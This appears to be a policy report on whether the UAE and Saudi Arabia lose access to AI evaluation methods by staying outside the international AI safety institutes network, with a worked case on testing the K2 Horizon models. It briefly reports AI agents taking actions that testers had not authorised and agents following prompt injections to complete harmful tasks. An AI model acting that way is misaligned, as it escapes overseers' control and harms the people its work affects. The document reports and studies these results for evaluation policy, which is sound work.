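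How much the members share privately is mostly unknown. The best-supported example comes from the second exercise, to which France contributed an internal cyber benchmark, according to Adan and colleagues. The members have also exchanged full sets of model answers, annotation sheets and views on borderline cases. Those who ran the third exercise must know which models they tested, but the report identifies the models only by letter.

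No published document lists the sensitive data that members exchange, sets rules for handling it or shows that every member receives it. For example, the record of France's benchmark does not show whether Kenya could open the benchmark. No public evidence shows whether members share results from unreleased models. The mission statement allows this but does not require it. Members may exchange a great deal under confidentiality agreements, or little beyond what the exercises require.

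### What only developers can grant

No published network document gives members a right to test a model before release, and no account of the joint exercises mentions an unreleased model. Singapore's institute could run Mistral Large for the second exercise because the model was publicly available.

Some institutes have their own arrangements with developers. AISI announced an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind on 11 December 2025. CAISI evaluates frontier models in partnership with American developers, and it drew on that experience for its draft guidance. These arrangements can shape the whole network's recommendations, but they do not give the other members a role in the tests.

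Even in the UK, pre-deployment testing is voluntary. In eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defends this approach but does not rule out a law. The debate followed tests in July 2026 in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that AISI had not authorised. AISI ran those tests with reduced safeguards, which ordinary customers presumably could not have obtained.

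Developers choose outside testers according to what they need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that the right mix of outside assessments depends on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold, which risks are of concern and what expertise the developer already has. Some assessments serve mainly to bring in specialist knowledge or extra help during a busy period. On that account, a tester's best way to gain access is to offer a skill the developer lacks, and a country can have such testers whether or not it belongs to the network.

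## Other agreements that might take the network's place

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have joined several other international agreements on AI since 2024. One of these would make the network unnecessary only if it gave governments methods for testing how models behave, and none appears to have done so yet. Most concern principles, reports of harm, or the security of chips and supply chains. In two declarations from the autumn of 2026, leaders called for wider access to testing. The UAE endorsed one of them, and Saudi Arabia was not listed as endorsing either when the declarations were published.

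| Agreement | UAE | Saudi Arabia | What it mainly offers a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | Since May 2024 | Not in May 2024 | A list of risks that developers should test for |
| Global Partnership on AI | Not in February 2026 | Since February 2026 | Policy exchange and monitoring of AI risks |
| AI agreements with the US, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Chips, data centres and investment |
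| Pax Silica | Since January 2026 | Not on a June 2026 list | Cooperation on supply chains |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Yes | Not on the launch list | A demand for mandatory testing and wider access to evaluation |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | A planned public collection of test methods |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | No | Protection of technology and infrastructure |

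### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. The process has a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Other governments can support the process by joining its Friends Group. Combs reports in *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* that the UAE joined in May 2024 alongside 49 other countries and was the only Arab state among them.

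Under the code, developers commit to pay attention to certain risks when they design their tests. For example, a model could make it easier for people, including those outside any government, to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could also copy itself or train other models.

The code therefore gives testers a useful list of what to look for but little guidance on how to test for it. A developer testing whether its model could copy itself would still have to decide what tools to give the model, how many attempts to allow and what success rate should cause alarm. The network's guidance and joint testing exercises address these kinds of choices.

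The code is also addressed to developers, so a government that joins the Friends Group does not have to test anything. The UAE could still use the code to ask its Technology Innovation Institute which of the listed risks it tests its Falcon models for. The institute had published no safety framework by December 2025.

The US, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea were all in the Friends Group in May 2024 and helped launch the network six months later, so they evidently didn't think the group did the same job.

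### The Global Partnership on AI and incident monitoring

Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI in February 2026. The OECD now hosts the partnership, which grew out of the G7 and has more than 40 member countries. Saudi Gazette (2026) reported that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, announced at the New Delhi summit that the kingdom was the first Arab country to join. He said the partnership would extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East and align the region's priorities with international standards.

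The OECD's best-known work of this sort is a public monitor that collects news reports of incidents in which AI caused harm or could have. If a newspaper reported that a Riyadh bank's chatbot was showing customers each other's balances, an entry in the monitor could prompt a bank in Amman to check its own chatbot for the same fault.

Incident records can also help testers decide what to test next. But a news report rarely includes the model's version, its settings or the exact prompts, so a tester may be unable to reproduce the failure. The number of recorded incidents also depends on how many journalists are looking for them, so a country may have few entries because its AI is safe or because its press reports few failures.

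Incident monitoring is least useful for the dangers that most worry the network's members, such as someone using a model to build a biological weapon. Until that happens, there is no incident to record, but an evaluation can detect beforehand that a model is able to help.

Saudi Gazette adds that Saudi Arabia ranks third worldwide for contributions to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, with more than 60 policies submitted. This shows that SDAIA is active in the OECD's work, but it is little evidence of testing, because a government can submit policies without having run a model.

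### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission demanded testing much more directly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes the text and the launch list.

The signatories called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They called on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every part of the world can draw on scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when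 a model's abilities cross a threshold.

Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, signed the call, as did Bahrain's foreign minister. Saudi Arabia was not on the list of signatories at launch, but the call remained open to leaders of other countries, so Saudi Arabia may have endorsed it since.

The passage on access is the most useful one to a country outside the network, though access to "trusted evaluation" could mean receiving the results of an evaluation or learning how to run one. If AISI tested a model and sent the UAE a reliable summary, that might be enough for a ministry deciding whether to buy the model. A test lab that wanted to check the result in Arabic would need the questions, the settings and probably some help with elicitation.

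The "mandatory" measures would also need government backing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. These include the two countries with the most important AI developers, the US and China. Of the network's ten members, only Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore were represented on the launch list, so the call cannot be taken as the network's position either.

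The UAE could still apply the call to its own developers without any other country's agreement. In 2024, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both based in Abu Dhabi, promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. The UAE's foreign minister has now endorsed a stricter rule.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Seven weeks after the call, another group of leaders and company executives signed a declaration in Paris that is also known as the Paris Call. It is separate from the February 2025 Paris summit statement. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They named the network and recognised that it could help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries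 across different regions".

They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold benchmarking tools, red-teaming protocols and stress test results.

Of the agreements discussed here, this one could come closest to replacing what the network offers, because it is meant to supply methods to everyone. A tester in Riyadh could use a red-teaming protocol from the repository whether or not the Saudi government had signed. But the signatories wrote only that the repository "could" contain such material, and they limited what they would publish to non-sensitive findings. The network's members already publish much non-sensitive work. The main gain might come from the companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, if they publish methods they now keep private.

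*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a harsher view from the French safety group CeSIA, which said the text lacked teeth. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and consistent with their existing arrangements, so a company that already chooses its own testers could keep doing so.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, including Bahrain, and says the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Neither version lists the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but either country could presumably still sign.

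The UAE signed a different French text at about the same time, which is easy to confuse with this one. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that the country was one of dozens to endorse a declaration on children and AI. Participants at the Paris Peace Forum were told that children must never be exposed to untested models, which is an argument for testing but doesn't provide a way to do it.

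### The 2025 agreements with the US

Both states have closer ties to the US than to any other member of the network. The UAE and the US announced an AI partnership in May 2025, centred on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and signed a memorandum on AI and energy that November. Saudi Arabia signed a broad economic partnership with the US, also in May 2025. Humain was to receive an initial 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia and the US added a memorandum on AI that promised the kingdom access to leading American systems.

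Access to a system in this sense means the access a customer gets. A Saudi ministry could pay to use an American model on permit applications, but it would still need the developer's agreement to test the model before its release or with reduced safeguards.

The UAE has also invested in AI developers, including Anthropic and xAI, according to *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026). Almheiri is the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, so her article naturally presents the relationship favorably. A large investor might find it easier to get a meeting with a developer, but a shareholding doesn't by itself give a government the right to test unreleased models.

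The agreements give the UAE and Saudi Arabia access to chips, which the network doesn't provide. Kenya gained none by joining, and nothing in the network's mission statement suggests that another member would. For a government whose first aim is to build data centres, an agreement with Washington is far more useful than a seat in a technical working group. This may explain why neither state has shown much public interest in the network, although neither government has said so.

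### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The US launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips. The *Pax Silica Declaration* recognises that "trustworthy systems" are essential to the participants' security and prosperity, but it starts from supply chains and economic security. The UAE joined in January 2026.

Reports differ on the size of Pax Silica. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) counts 35 member countries after the group's second summit, in June 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and explains that 35 economies signed a joint statement on AI at the summit. Bean's account is more convincing, because Middle East AI News itself notes that Bahrain signed the statement without having been admitted to the group.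 The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names the UAE and Qatar among the members, but not Saudi Arabia.

The signatories of the joint statement committed to AI regulation that favours innovation, joint research on energy and critical minerals, and cooperation on chips. They also agreed to explore exporting AI technology together. Middle East AI News lists no work on model evaluation among these commitments.

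Ten members went further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration has no connection with the network's first meeting, which took place in the same city in November 2024. The two are even easier to confuse because six of the ten signatories belong to the network.

The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technology includes software, materials and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems.

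A frontier model's weights would presumably count as sensitive technology, so under the declaration the UAE might work with the US to prevent spies from copying weights stored in Abu Dhabi. The two governments could do this very well without learning how the model could help a criminal who bought a subscription.

The declaration proposes five working groups, and the one on security and resilience could in principle take up model testing. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration creates no treaty-like obligations and leaves specific measures to later decisions.

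The funding is also directed at supply chains rather than testing. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced plans in March 2026 to allocate $250 million to minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, though the article found no record of how much had been spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Even $50 million would fund a typical AI safety institute for several years.

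Pax Silica brings Emirati officials into regular contact with network members such as the UK, Japan and Singapore, but most of the people who meet there do not work on the network. The State Department runs the initiative through its under secretary for economic affairs, whereas CAISI, the American member of the network, belongs to the Commerce Department. The UAE's delegation in June came largely from the foreign ministry, G42 and related companies, and the telecommunications regulator. Published accounts of the delegation do not mention the Cybersecurity Council, which governs the national test lab.

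### Tracking chips and testing models

The UAE's main technical contribution to Pax Silica is a way to monitor advanced American chips. In February 2026, G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where these chips are in its data centres, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It would rely on hard-to-forge cryptographic records instead of periodic audits. At the June summit, the UAE government proposed an assurance platform for Pax Silica with the same purpose, apparently building on G42's work. Almheiri writes as though American partners can already see this information through G42's system.

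"Assurance" here means evidence that lets someone else trust you. People also use the word for evidence about models, which causes confusion. Suppose the US has approved exporting 10,000 chips to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and the system shows that all 10,000 are still in the building and an approved customer is using 2,000 of them. An American official can be fairly confident that nobody has shipped 500 to China or rented them to a banned company.

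The official still doesn't know what the customer's model can do. It might be able to break into a bank's computers, or it might be an agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email. In either case the system would report no problem, because every chip would be in the right place. An evaluation could show that the model is good at hacking, but it wouldn't detect missing chips.

G42's system draws on NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls for computer systems, while the network's guidance on evaluation draws on NIST AI 800-2. The two standards are easy to confuse because the same agency publishes both and their numbers look alike, but an organisation could follow every control in the first without running any test described in the second.

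Chip tracking could still support testing. If the system records how much computing each customer uses, an unusually long run on thousands of chips might show that someone is training a large model, and the government could ask for an evaluation before its release. The UAE would need a team able to do the evaluation and a rule requiring the customer to cooperate, and G42's proposal includes neither.

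In chip tracking, the UAE discloses information so that the US can check its conduct, whereas governments in a joint testing exercise compare their findings on a model. An Emirati engineer could run a chip-tracking system for years without learning any of the skills used in joint testing.

The difference will matter more as the UAE uses AI more widely. According to Almheiri, the country's president wants AI agents to run half of federal government operations within two years. Records showing that an agent ran on properly licensed chips will be of little help if it sends a citizen's medical file to the wrong person.

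### A proposal for closer cooperation with the US

Two AI policy researchers have proposed that the US build on its agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Three of their recommendations are relevant to testing: a programme for sharing information about AI, joint investment in AI safety and security research, and joint standards for frontier AI.

The information-sharing programme would cover planned training runs of the most advanced models. Governments might tell each other when a run will begin and end, how much computing power it will use, what sort of data the developer will train on and how well that data is protected. They might also share an assessment of the finished model's expected capabilities.

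This goes further than the network in one respect, because the network gives its members no right to hear about unreleased models. If an American developer planned to train a model in Abu Dhabi that it expected to be good at hacking, the Cybersecurity Council could use the warning to prepare banks and hospitals. But developers are sometimes surprised by what their own models can do, so somebody still has to test the finished model.

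The investment programme would steer Emirati and Saudi funds into young American companies working on neglected problems in AI security. The researchers suggest tools for third-party evaluation and ways of overseeing and controlling AI systems as possible subjects. This is the recommendation closest to the network's own work. Whether the two governments would learn anything from it depends on the contracts, since a fund can own part of a testing company without sending anyone to work there. They would learn more from a condition that Emirati or Saudi engineers spend a year with the company's testers than from owning shares.

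For the joint standards, the governments would first align standards that already have international support, such as the UK's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, and then move on to priorities that NIST has identified. This starting point suits the UAE, whose test lab concentrates on attacks against AI systems, but it would leave tests for dangerous abilities until later.

If the US and the two states did all of this, it could replace a fair part of what membership offers. Emirati and Saudi testers who worked directly with CAISI would learn from the body that has most influenced the network's guidance. They could also run a joint test in Arabic and English, and would learn more from it about how AI systems perform in Arabic than from the network's two later exercises, which didn't include the language.

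A bilateral arrangement would show less about how results vary between teams. When Singapore, Japan, the UK and others test the same model, an unusual result from one team stands out. If only two teams test it and their results differ, it is harder to tell which one made a mistake. The US could also end a bilateral programme on its own, for example during a trade dispute, whereas a network of ten can continue when one member sits out, as it did in the third joint exercise.

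There is also reason to doubt that the US would share its most sensitive methods. The researchers address their recommendations to the American government and describe its relations with both states as transactional. They propose closer ties, but they worry about chip smuggling and continuing links with Chinese technology companies, and they recommend outside audits of Gulf data centres. A government that followed this advice would probably share standards and general research readily, but be much slower to share questions about biological weapons.

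### How the two states' paths differ

The UAE has joined more of these agreements than Saudi Arabia and tied itself more closely to the US. It joined Pax Silica within about a month of the launch and offered its own technology as a model for the other members. It has also endorsed a demand for mandatory testing that the US did not sign. Its government seems willing to support strong language on safety as long as doing so doesn't disrupt the supply of chips.

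Saudi Arabia also has American chips and a memorandum with the US, but it was missing from the list of Pax Silica members in June and the list of San Francisco signatories in November. The reason is unclear. The US wants to work with the kingdom on some of the same subjects. The two governments agreed in November 2025 to cooperate on critical minerals, and the US defence department is investing in a rare earths refinery in Saudi Arabia. Saudi links with Chinese technology firms may have counted against the kingdom, but the UAE has such links too.

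In multilateral work, Saudi Arabia has relied on the OECD, where SDAIA can contribute the policies and frameworks it already produces. For now, this brings the kingdom no closer to running tests. The OECD work could become useful if the network adopts CSIS's 2024 suggestion that countries without enough expertise to join should work with the network through bodies such as the OECD. Saudi Arabia would then already have a seat in an OECD-hosted partnership on AI, while the UAE might have to apply for one despite its agreements with Washington.

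## Does staying outside cost access to evaluation methods?

The argument that the UAE and Saudi Arabia lose access to evaluation methods by staying outside the network has four premises:

1. The network's methods are useful.
2. Governments outside the network get them late, in part or not at all.
3. The two states would use the methods if they had them.
4. Nothing else supplies them.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If the methods were useful but available to everyone, for example, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would lose nothing by staying outside. The premise about late or partial access is the weakest, because the members publish most of what they agree on.

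### Are the methods useful?

The members changed their own practice after working together, which is the best evidence that the methods are useful. In the safeguards exercise of February 2025, they relied on one judge model and found that it made too many mistakes. Five months later they used two judges and recorded more about the quality of each answer, as Seah and colleagues report. The members also translated the instructions for the agents and judges to see whether the language affected the results.

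Working together also raised questions that a single team might miss. An agent's tools are small programs, and the members had to decide how much of the code to translate. They agreed to follow each language's coding habits as far as possible, so the test would resemble the software an agent would use in practice.

A sceptic could reply that a competent laboratory already knows most of this. MBZUAI's researchers ran their own safety tests although the UAE is not a member of the network. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on the K2 Horizon models, describes 88 sets of safety questions in English and 311 agent tasks, each run on a fresh, isolated machine.

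But the same tests show why shared guidance helps. The researchers ran each question and task once per model, but the network recommends several trials. Only 40 of the agent tasks contained a prompt injection, and the largest model fully refused one of them, or 2.5%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 13%. The low refusal rate is still worrying, but another laboratory could easily get a figure several times higher even if neither made a mistake.

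### What outsiders get late or not at all

Members see the work earlier than outsiders, who got the full guidance about seven months after the workshops that led to it. According to Singapore AISI, members that had run no tests in the pilot exercise still discussed the preliminary findings.

Members also hear the reasoning behind a method. During the safeguards exercise, the annotators disagreed about answers that were neither acceptable nor unacceptable, such as gibberish. Vij and colleagues write that the members discussed the problem and added a "not applicable" category. The finished report includes the category but leaves out most of the discussion.

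However, the members wrote their guidance for outsiders too. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that businesses and governments "in the Network and outside of it" will need good evaluators. A seven-month wait also matters little for advice that stays true for years, such as keeping tuning questions separate from test questions, though it would matter much more for news of a jailbreak that works this week.

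The stronger reply is that members withhold the most sensitive material, which a government worried about weapons or cyberattacks would want most. But membership may not be enough to get it. In 2024, Adan and colleagues suggested that institutes might share methods for testing national security risks only where their governments already shared intelligence and had secure systems. According to ISED, Canada's institute would vet each recipient of sensitive details, and the "trusted actors" who might receive them include governments in general. On those terms, membership would neither guarantee access nor be required for it.

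### A worked case: testing K2 Horizon

Suppose a team at the UAE's Cybersecurity Council has to advise ministries that want to use the largest version of K2 Horizon to answer residents' questions in Arabic. The team wants to know whether the model refuses harmful requests as reliably in Arabic as in English, and how much it could help a hacker or someone trying to make a weapon.

MBZUAI (2026) released the models and code under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, so a team in Riyadh could do the same work.

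| Step | Is public material enough? | What membership might add | What the team needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing objectives | Yes | Little | A decision-maker who will act on the result |
| Picking benchmarks | Mostly | Unpublished test questions | Speakers to adapt the questions to Gulf Arabic |
| Elicitation | Enough to start | Advice from experienced testers | Engineers and computers |
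| Testing dangerous knowledge | Only in part | Contacts who hold sensitive tests | Vetted experts, a secure site and permission |
| Comparing results | Software and prompts, yes | A ready group of partners | A partner's time |

The team begins with its objectives. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring and to measure each part separately. "Safe in Arabic" has at least two parts, comprehension and refusal, because a model that barely understands Arabic may fail to help a criminal only because it answers badly. The team therefore tests comprehension with harmless questions before it tests refusals.

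The UAE government must also decide what test result would change its advice to ministries. For example, it might tell them to add a filter if the model performs more than five percentage points worse in Arabic than in English. Public guidance explains how to frame that decision, but someone in the government has to make it and ensure that ministries comply.

The network's guidance does not cover refusal tests, so the team has to look elsewhere for benchmarks. It can start by making an Emirati version of the 699 English prompts from the safeguards exercise. If the model handles 85% of the English prompts acceptably, a simple comparison with only 699 prompts in each set would usually detect a drop to 79% in Arabic, but could easily miss a drop to 82%.

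For local material, the team can use a test by MBZUAI researchers made up of harmful requests about Emirati officials, public bodies and infrastructure. On 200 prompts drawn from the test, K2 Horizon failed to refuse one, while two leading foreign models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each failed to refuse eight. The researchers think those two models did not identify some requests as harmful because they lacked regional context. Joining the network would not supply that context, since no member has built a similar test for the Gulf in the published exercises.

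K2 Horizon's openness also lets the team search 21.6 terabytes of training data for the test questions. The search would be incomplete because MBZUAI released the programs that generate the data for the later stages of training, rather than the data itself. But few evaluators can check a large model this thoroughly.

Elicitation matters most for the hacking question. The team can follow the network's advice on splitting its tasks and use AISI's published protocol. Because it has the weights, it can also retrain the model to stop refusing, or test a copy saved before the final stages of training. A member institute would need the developer's help to do either with a closed model.

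The largest model takes up about 706 gibibytes uncompressed. MBZUAI also offers a compressed version of about 214 gibibytes, which scored 0.7 points lower on average across three public benchmarks. Compression might affect hacking ability more, so the team should test the version the ministries will use and record which version it tested.

Experience using evaluation tools is harder to get than the tools themselves, which can be downloaded. Suppose the team's agent solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks after two weeks of tuning. The team has to judge whether 30 is close to the model's limit. Someone who has tuned many similar agents might notice that this one wastes most of its steps rereading the same files, and suggest a fix that raises the score to 45. Membership would make it easier to find and consult such a person. No published evidence shows how large this benefit is, and the team could also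 hire someone with the experience.

Dangerous knowledge is the hardest thing to test. MBZUAI's researchers didn't include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in their safety tests, and the network's guidance leaves out the kinds of test that would measure it best. Public benchmarks could show roughly how much biology the model knows, but a high score wouldn't show whether it can guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure.

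To find that out, the team would need experts who can recognize a dangerous answer, a secure place to work and probably questions that another government keeps private. Membership might introduce the team to the people who have those questions. It would not by itself provide the experts or the security clearance, and no network document includes a promise to share the questions.

The timing also limits what the team can do about a bad result. Anyone can already download K2 Horizon, so MBZUAI could not withdraw it. The team could still warn MBZUAI before it releases the next model and privately warn other governments.

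Finally, the team wants a foreign institute to check its results. Suppose the team finds that 78% of 500 Arabic answers are acceptable, while testers in Singapore report 89% for the same answers. The two groups might agree about every answer but count gibberish differently. If 390 answers were acceptable, 50 were unacceptable and 60 were gibberish, counting the gibberish as failures gives 78%. Excluding it as not applicable gives 390 out of 440, or 89%.

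Membership is most useful at this step. The members have run the same tests on different software, compared notes and fixed code together, so a new member would join people who are used to finding such differences. An outside check would also be more useful than usual, because the Council would be judging a model from a state university. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose this kind of relationship.

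But the team could ask Singapore for help without being a member, much as Germany's aerospace centre worked with Japan's institute. Singapore could also run K2 Horizon without anyone's permission, since the weights are public. It would only have to decide that the work was worth its staff's time, and membership would not oblige it to help.

The team can therefore do most of the work in this case with public material and local resources. However, K2 Horizon is an easy model to study. The team could not retrain a closed American model or search its training data, and would need the developer's permission to test it before release. Network members need that permission too.

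### Would the two states use the methods?

The UAE has strong reasons to use good test methods, since it plans to hand much of its government's work to AI agents. MBZUAI says it is training 80,000 federal employees as experts in such agents. In 25 of the 40 tasks with a prompt injection, the largest K2 Horizon model at least partly completed the harmful task. *K2-Horizon* concludes that its results do not support unattended use of agents built on any model in the family.

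The Saudi case for using the methods is thinner, and rests mainly on the testing requirement in SDAIA's draft policy.

One objection is that both states lack trained staff and an office with a mandate to test AI for dangerous abilities, and that joining the network would provide neither. Kenya is the best test of this objection because it joined with little capacity of its own.

Kenya's envoy, Ambassador Thigo, hoped the network would "share knowledge, and avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenyan staff gained experience in the safeguards exercise, where they checked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Five months later, in the exercise on agents, they wrote fraud tasks and the simulated tools to go with them.

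Yet Adan and colleagues (2026) find that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years but, on the public record, no computers of its own for testing. Four institutes other than the leaders contributed substantially to the design of the exercise on agents, and of those four only Kenya's did not run models. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* also treats Kenya's participation as an encouraging first step that must still be backed by the technical capacity to test imported models.

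Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, and only two reached what they call high independence. In both, the African team designed the work and controlled its computers. One of them, a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, paid for by a foundation grant. Neither team needed a government seat in the network. Adan and colleagues warn that their definition of independence includes the ability to run tests, so the link between the two is partly true by definition, but the cases show that a small team can do good work outside the network.

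The best reply to the objection is that joint exercises also train staff, and Kenya's progress from checking answers to writing tasks supports this. But people mostly learn the jobs they are given, and there is no sign that Kenyan staff learned to run an evaluation from start to finish.

The UAE might gain more from an exercise than Kenya did, because it has the computers that Kenya lacks and MBZUAI has people who can run large tests. The government would have to lend some of those people to the Cybersecurity Council or give the university a mandate. Saudi Arabia also has computers, but no known team to send. Hiring five evaluators there would probably help more than a seat in the network, and would make a later seat much more useful.

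### Does anything else supply them?

None of the other agreements that the two states have joined supplies working test methods yet, but a government can also get methods from other sources. NAAIMES recommends work by organisations outside the network for two important subjects that the network's guidance leaves out: a protocol from METR for testing agents, and a paper from RAND, an American research organisation, for studies of whether a model makes people better at a task. G42 has already worked with METR on its safety framework.

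The network's main advantage over these sources is that several governments can run the same test and debate the differences in their results. A government cannot get this from METR's protocol or RAND's paper, and could get only some of it from a bilateral partner.

In late 2026, though, even members may not be getting much of this, as they have published no joint exercises since July 2025. A government that joined now would get meetings and drafts, and perhaps a place in the next exercise if there is one.

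### Reading a standard and helping to write it

By staying outside the network, the UAE and Saudi Arabia more clearly lose influence than access. An Emirati official can read the network's guidance the day it appears, but has no seat at the meetings where members decide which languages to test, which risks to look for and which models to use.

The members picked languages that their own staff spoke, so Arabic could be left out without anyone opposing it. An Emirati or Saudi member could have offered to translate the prompts and check the answers, as Kenya did for Kiswahili.

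Kenya also used its fraud tasks to bring in risks that concerned it. A Gulf member might have proposed testing whether a forged letter could make an AI agent that handles visa applications release another applicant's passport number.

Membership gives only some of this influence. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing content, such as tasks or a language, and setting the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. Kenya contributed content, while Singapore and the UK led the exercise and the main analysis. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in joint testing be able to use the models directly and lead at least one part of the work. Without such terms, a Gulf member might spend most of its time on translation.

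Influence could also matter commercially. In 2024, CSIS argued that agreed definitions and procedures would make trade easier, because a company might otherwise have to prove its product safe in ten ways for ten governments. It also thought the EU's AI Office might draw on the network's work in writing detailed rules for developers, and it urged the US to use its seat to promote American interests. If G42 or MBZUAI wants to offer a model in Europe, it may one day have to pass tests developed from discussions the UAE did not attend.

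Outsiders can contribute in some ways. Anyone could comment on the American draft that shaped the network's guidance. According to AISI, industry leaders and civil society organisations joined the members at their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, so an Emirati company could perhaps attend a future meeting. But commenting on a finished draft gives outsiders less influence than helping to choose its subject would.

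This loss may soon grow, because the members plan to write guidance on AI agents next. Few governments have promised to hand as much work to agents as the UAE has. If the guidance suits English-language coding agents better than Arabic-language agents that process visas, the UAE will have to adapt it alone.

### What the network loses

The two states' absence also hurts the network. In 2024, Adan and colleagues argued that wider membership could bring money, staff and facilities, and might reveal safety problems that existing members had overlooked. The UAE could offer all of these. Its researchers have already written harmful requests that two leading models failed to recognise, the kind of gap members were looking for when they tested safeguards across languages.

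The network's largest loss may be the Gulf states' knowledge of Arabic. Judge models vary in accuracy by language, and nobody in the network has published a figure for Arabic. A member that used a judge model on Arabic answers would not know how far to trust it. A few dozen Gulf annotators could provide a first estimate of its accuracy within weeks.

The network's members can use K2 Horizon without admitting the UAE. MBZUAI saved 380 copies of its models at different points in training, and an institute could use them to study when a model learns to refuse dangerous requests. But an institute that finds a strange result would still benefit from working with the people who trained the model.

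### Why members might hesitate

Links to China are the best-documented worry, and even American researchers who favour closer ties with the UAE and Saudi Arabia share it. A network member might fear that a sensitive test or a good elicitation technique would reach a Chinese company through a shared supplier. The UAE has reduced this concern by accepting American security conditions on chips, but those conditions do not cover test methods.

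Adan and colleagues gave general reasons for caution in 2024. New members may have weak cybersecurity, and developers may be less willing to work with an institute if they expect it to share the results widely. Adan and colleagues did not accuse the UAE or Saudi Arabia of poor security.

The UAE's stakes in Anthropic and xAI could make other developers even more cautious, though this is an inference. If Emirati officials saw confidential test results for OpenAI's next model, OpenAI might wonder whether its competitors' investors would hear about them.

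State surveillance is another possible concern, though this too is an inference, and no member is known to have taken this position. Testers look for ways to make a model reveal private information or help track a person, so that developers can block those methods. A security agency could use the same findings against critics of the government. Existing members have security agencies too, but they might worry more about sharing such findings with monarchies where courts and newspapers have less power to expose abuse.

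These reasons mostly concern sensitive material, so they do not explain why an Emirati team could not translate a public set of prompts into Arabic, run them on K2 Horizon and compare the scores with Singapore's. The members could invite the UAE or Saudi Arabia to join one such exercise without sharing private tests or offering either state a permanent seat.
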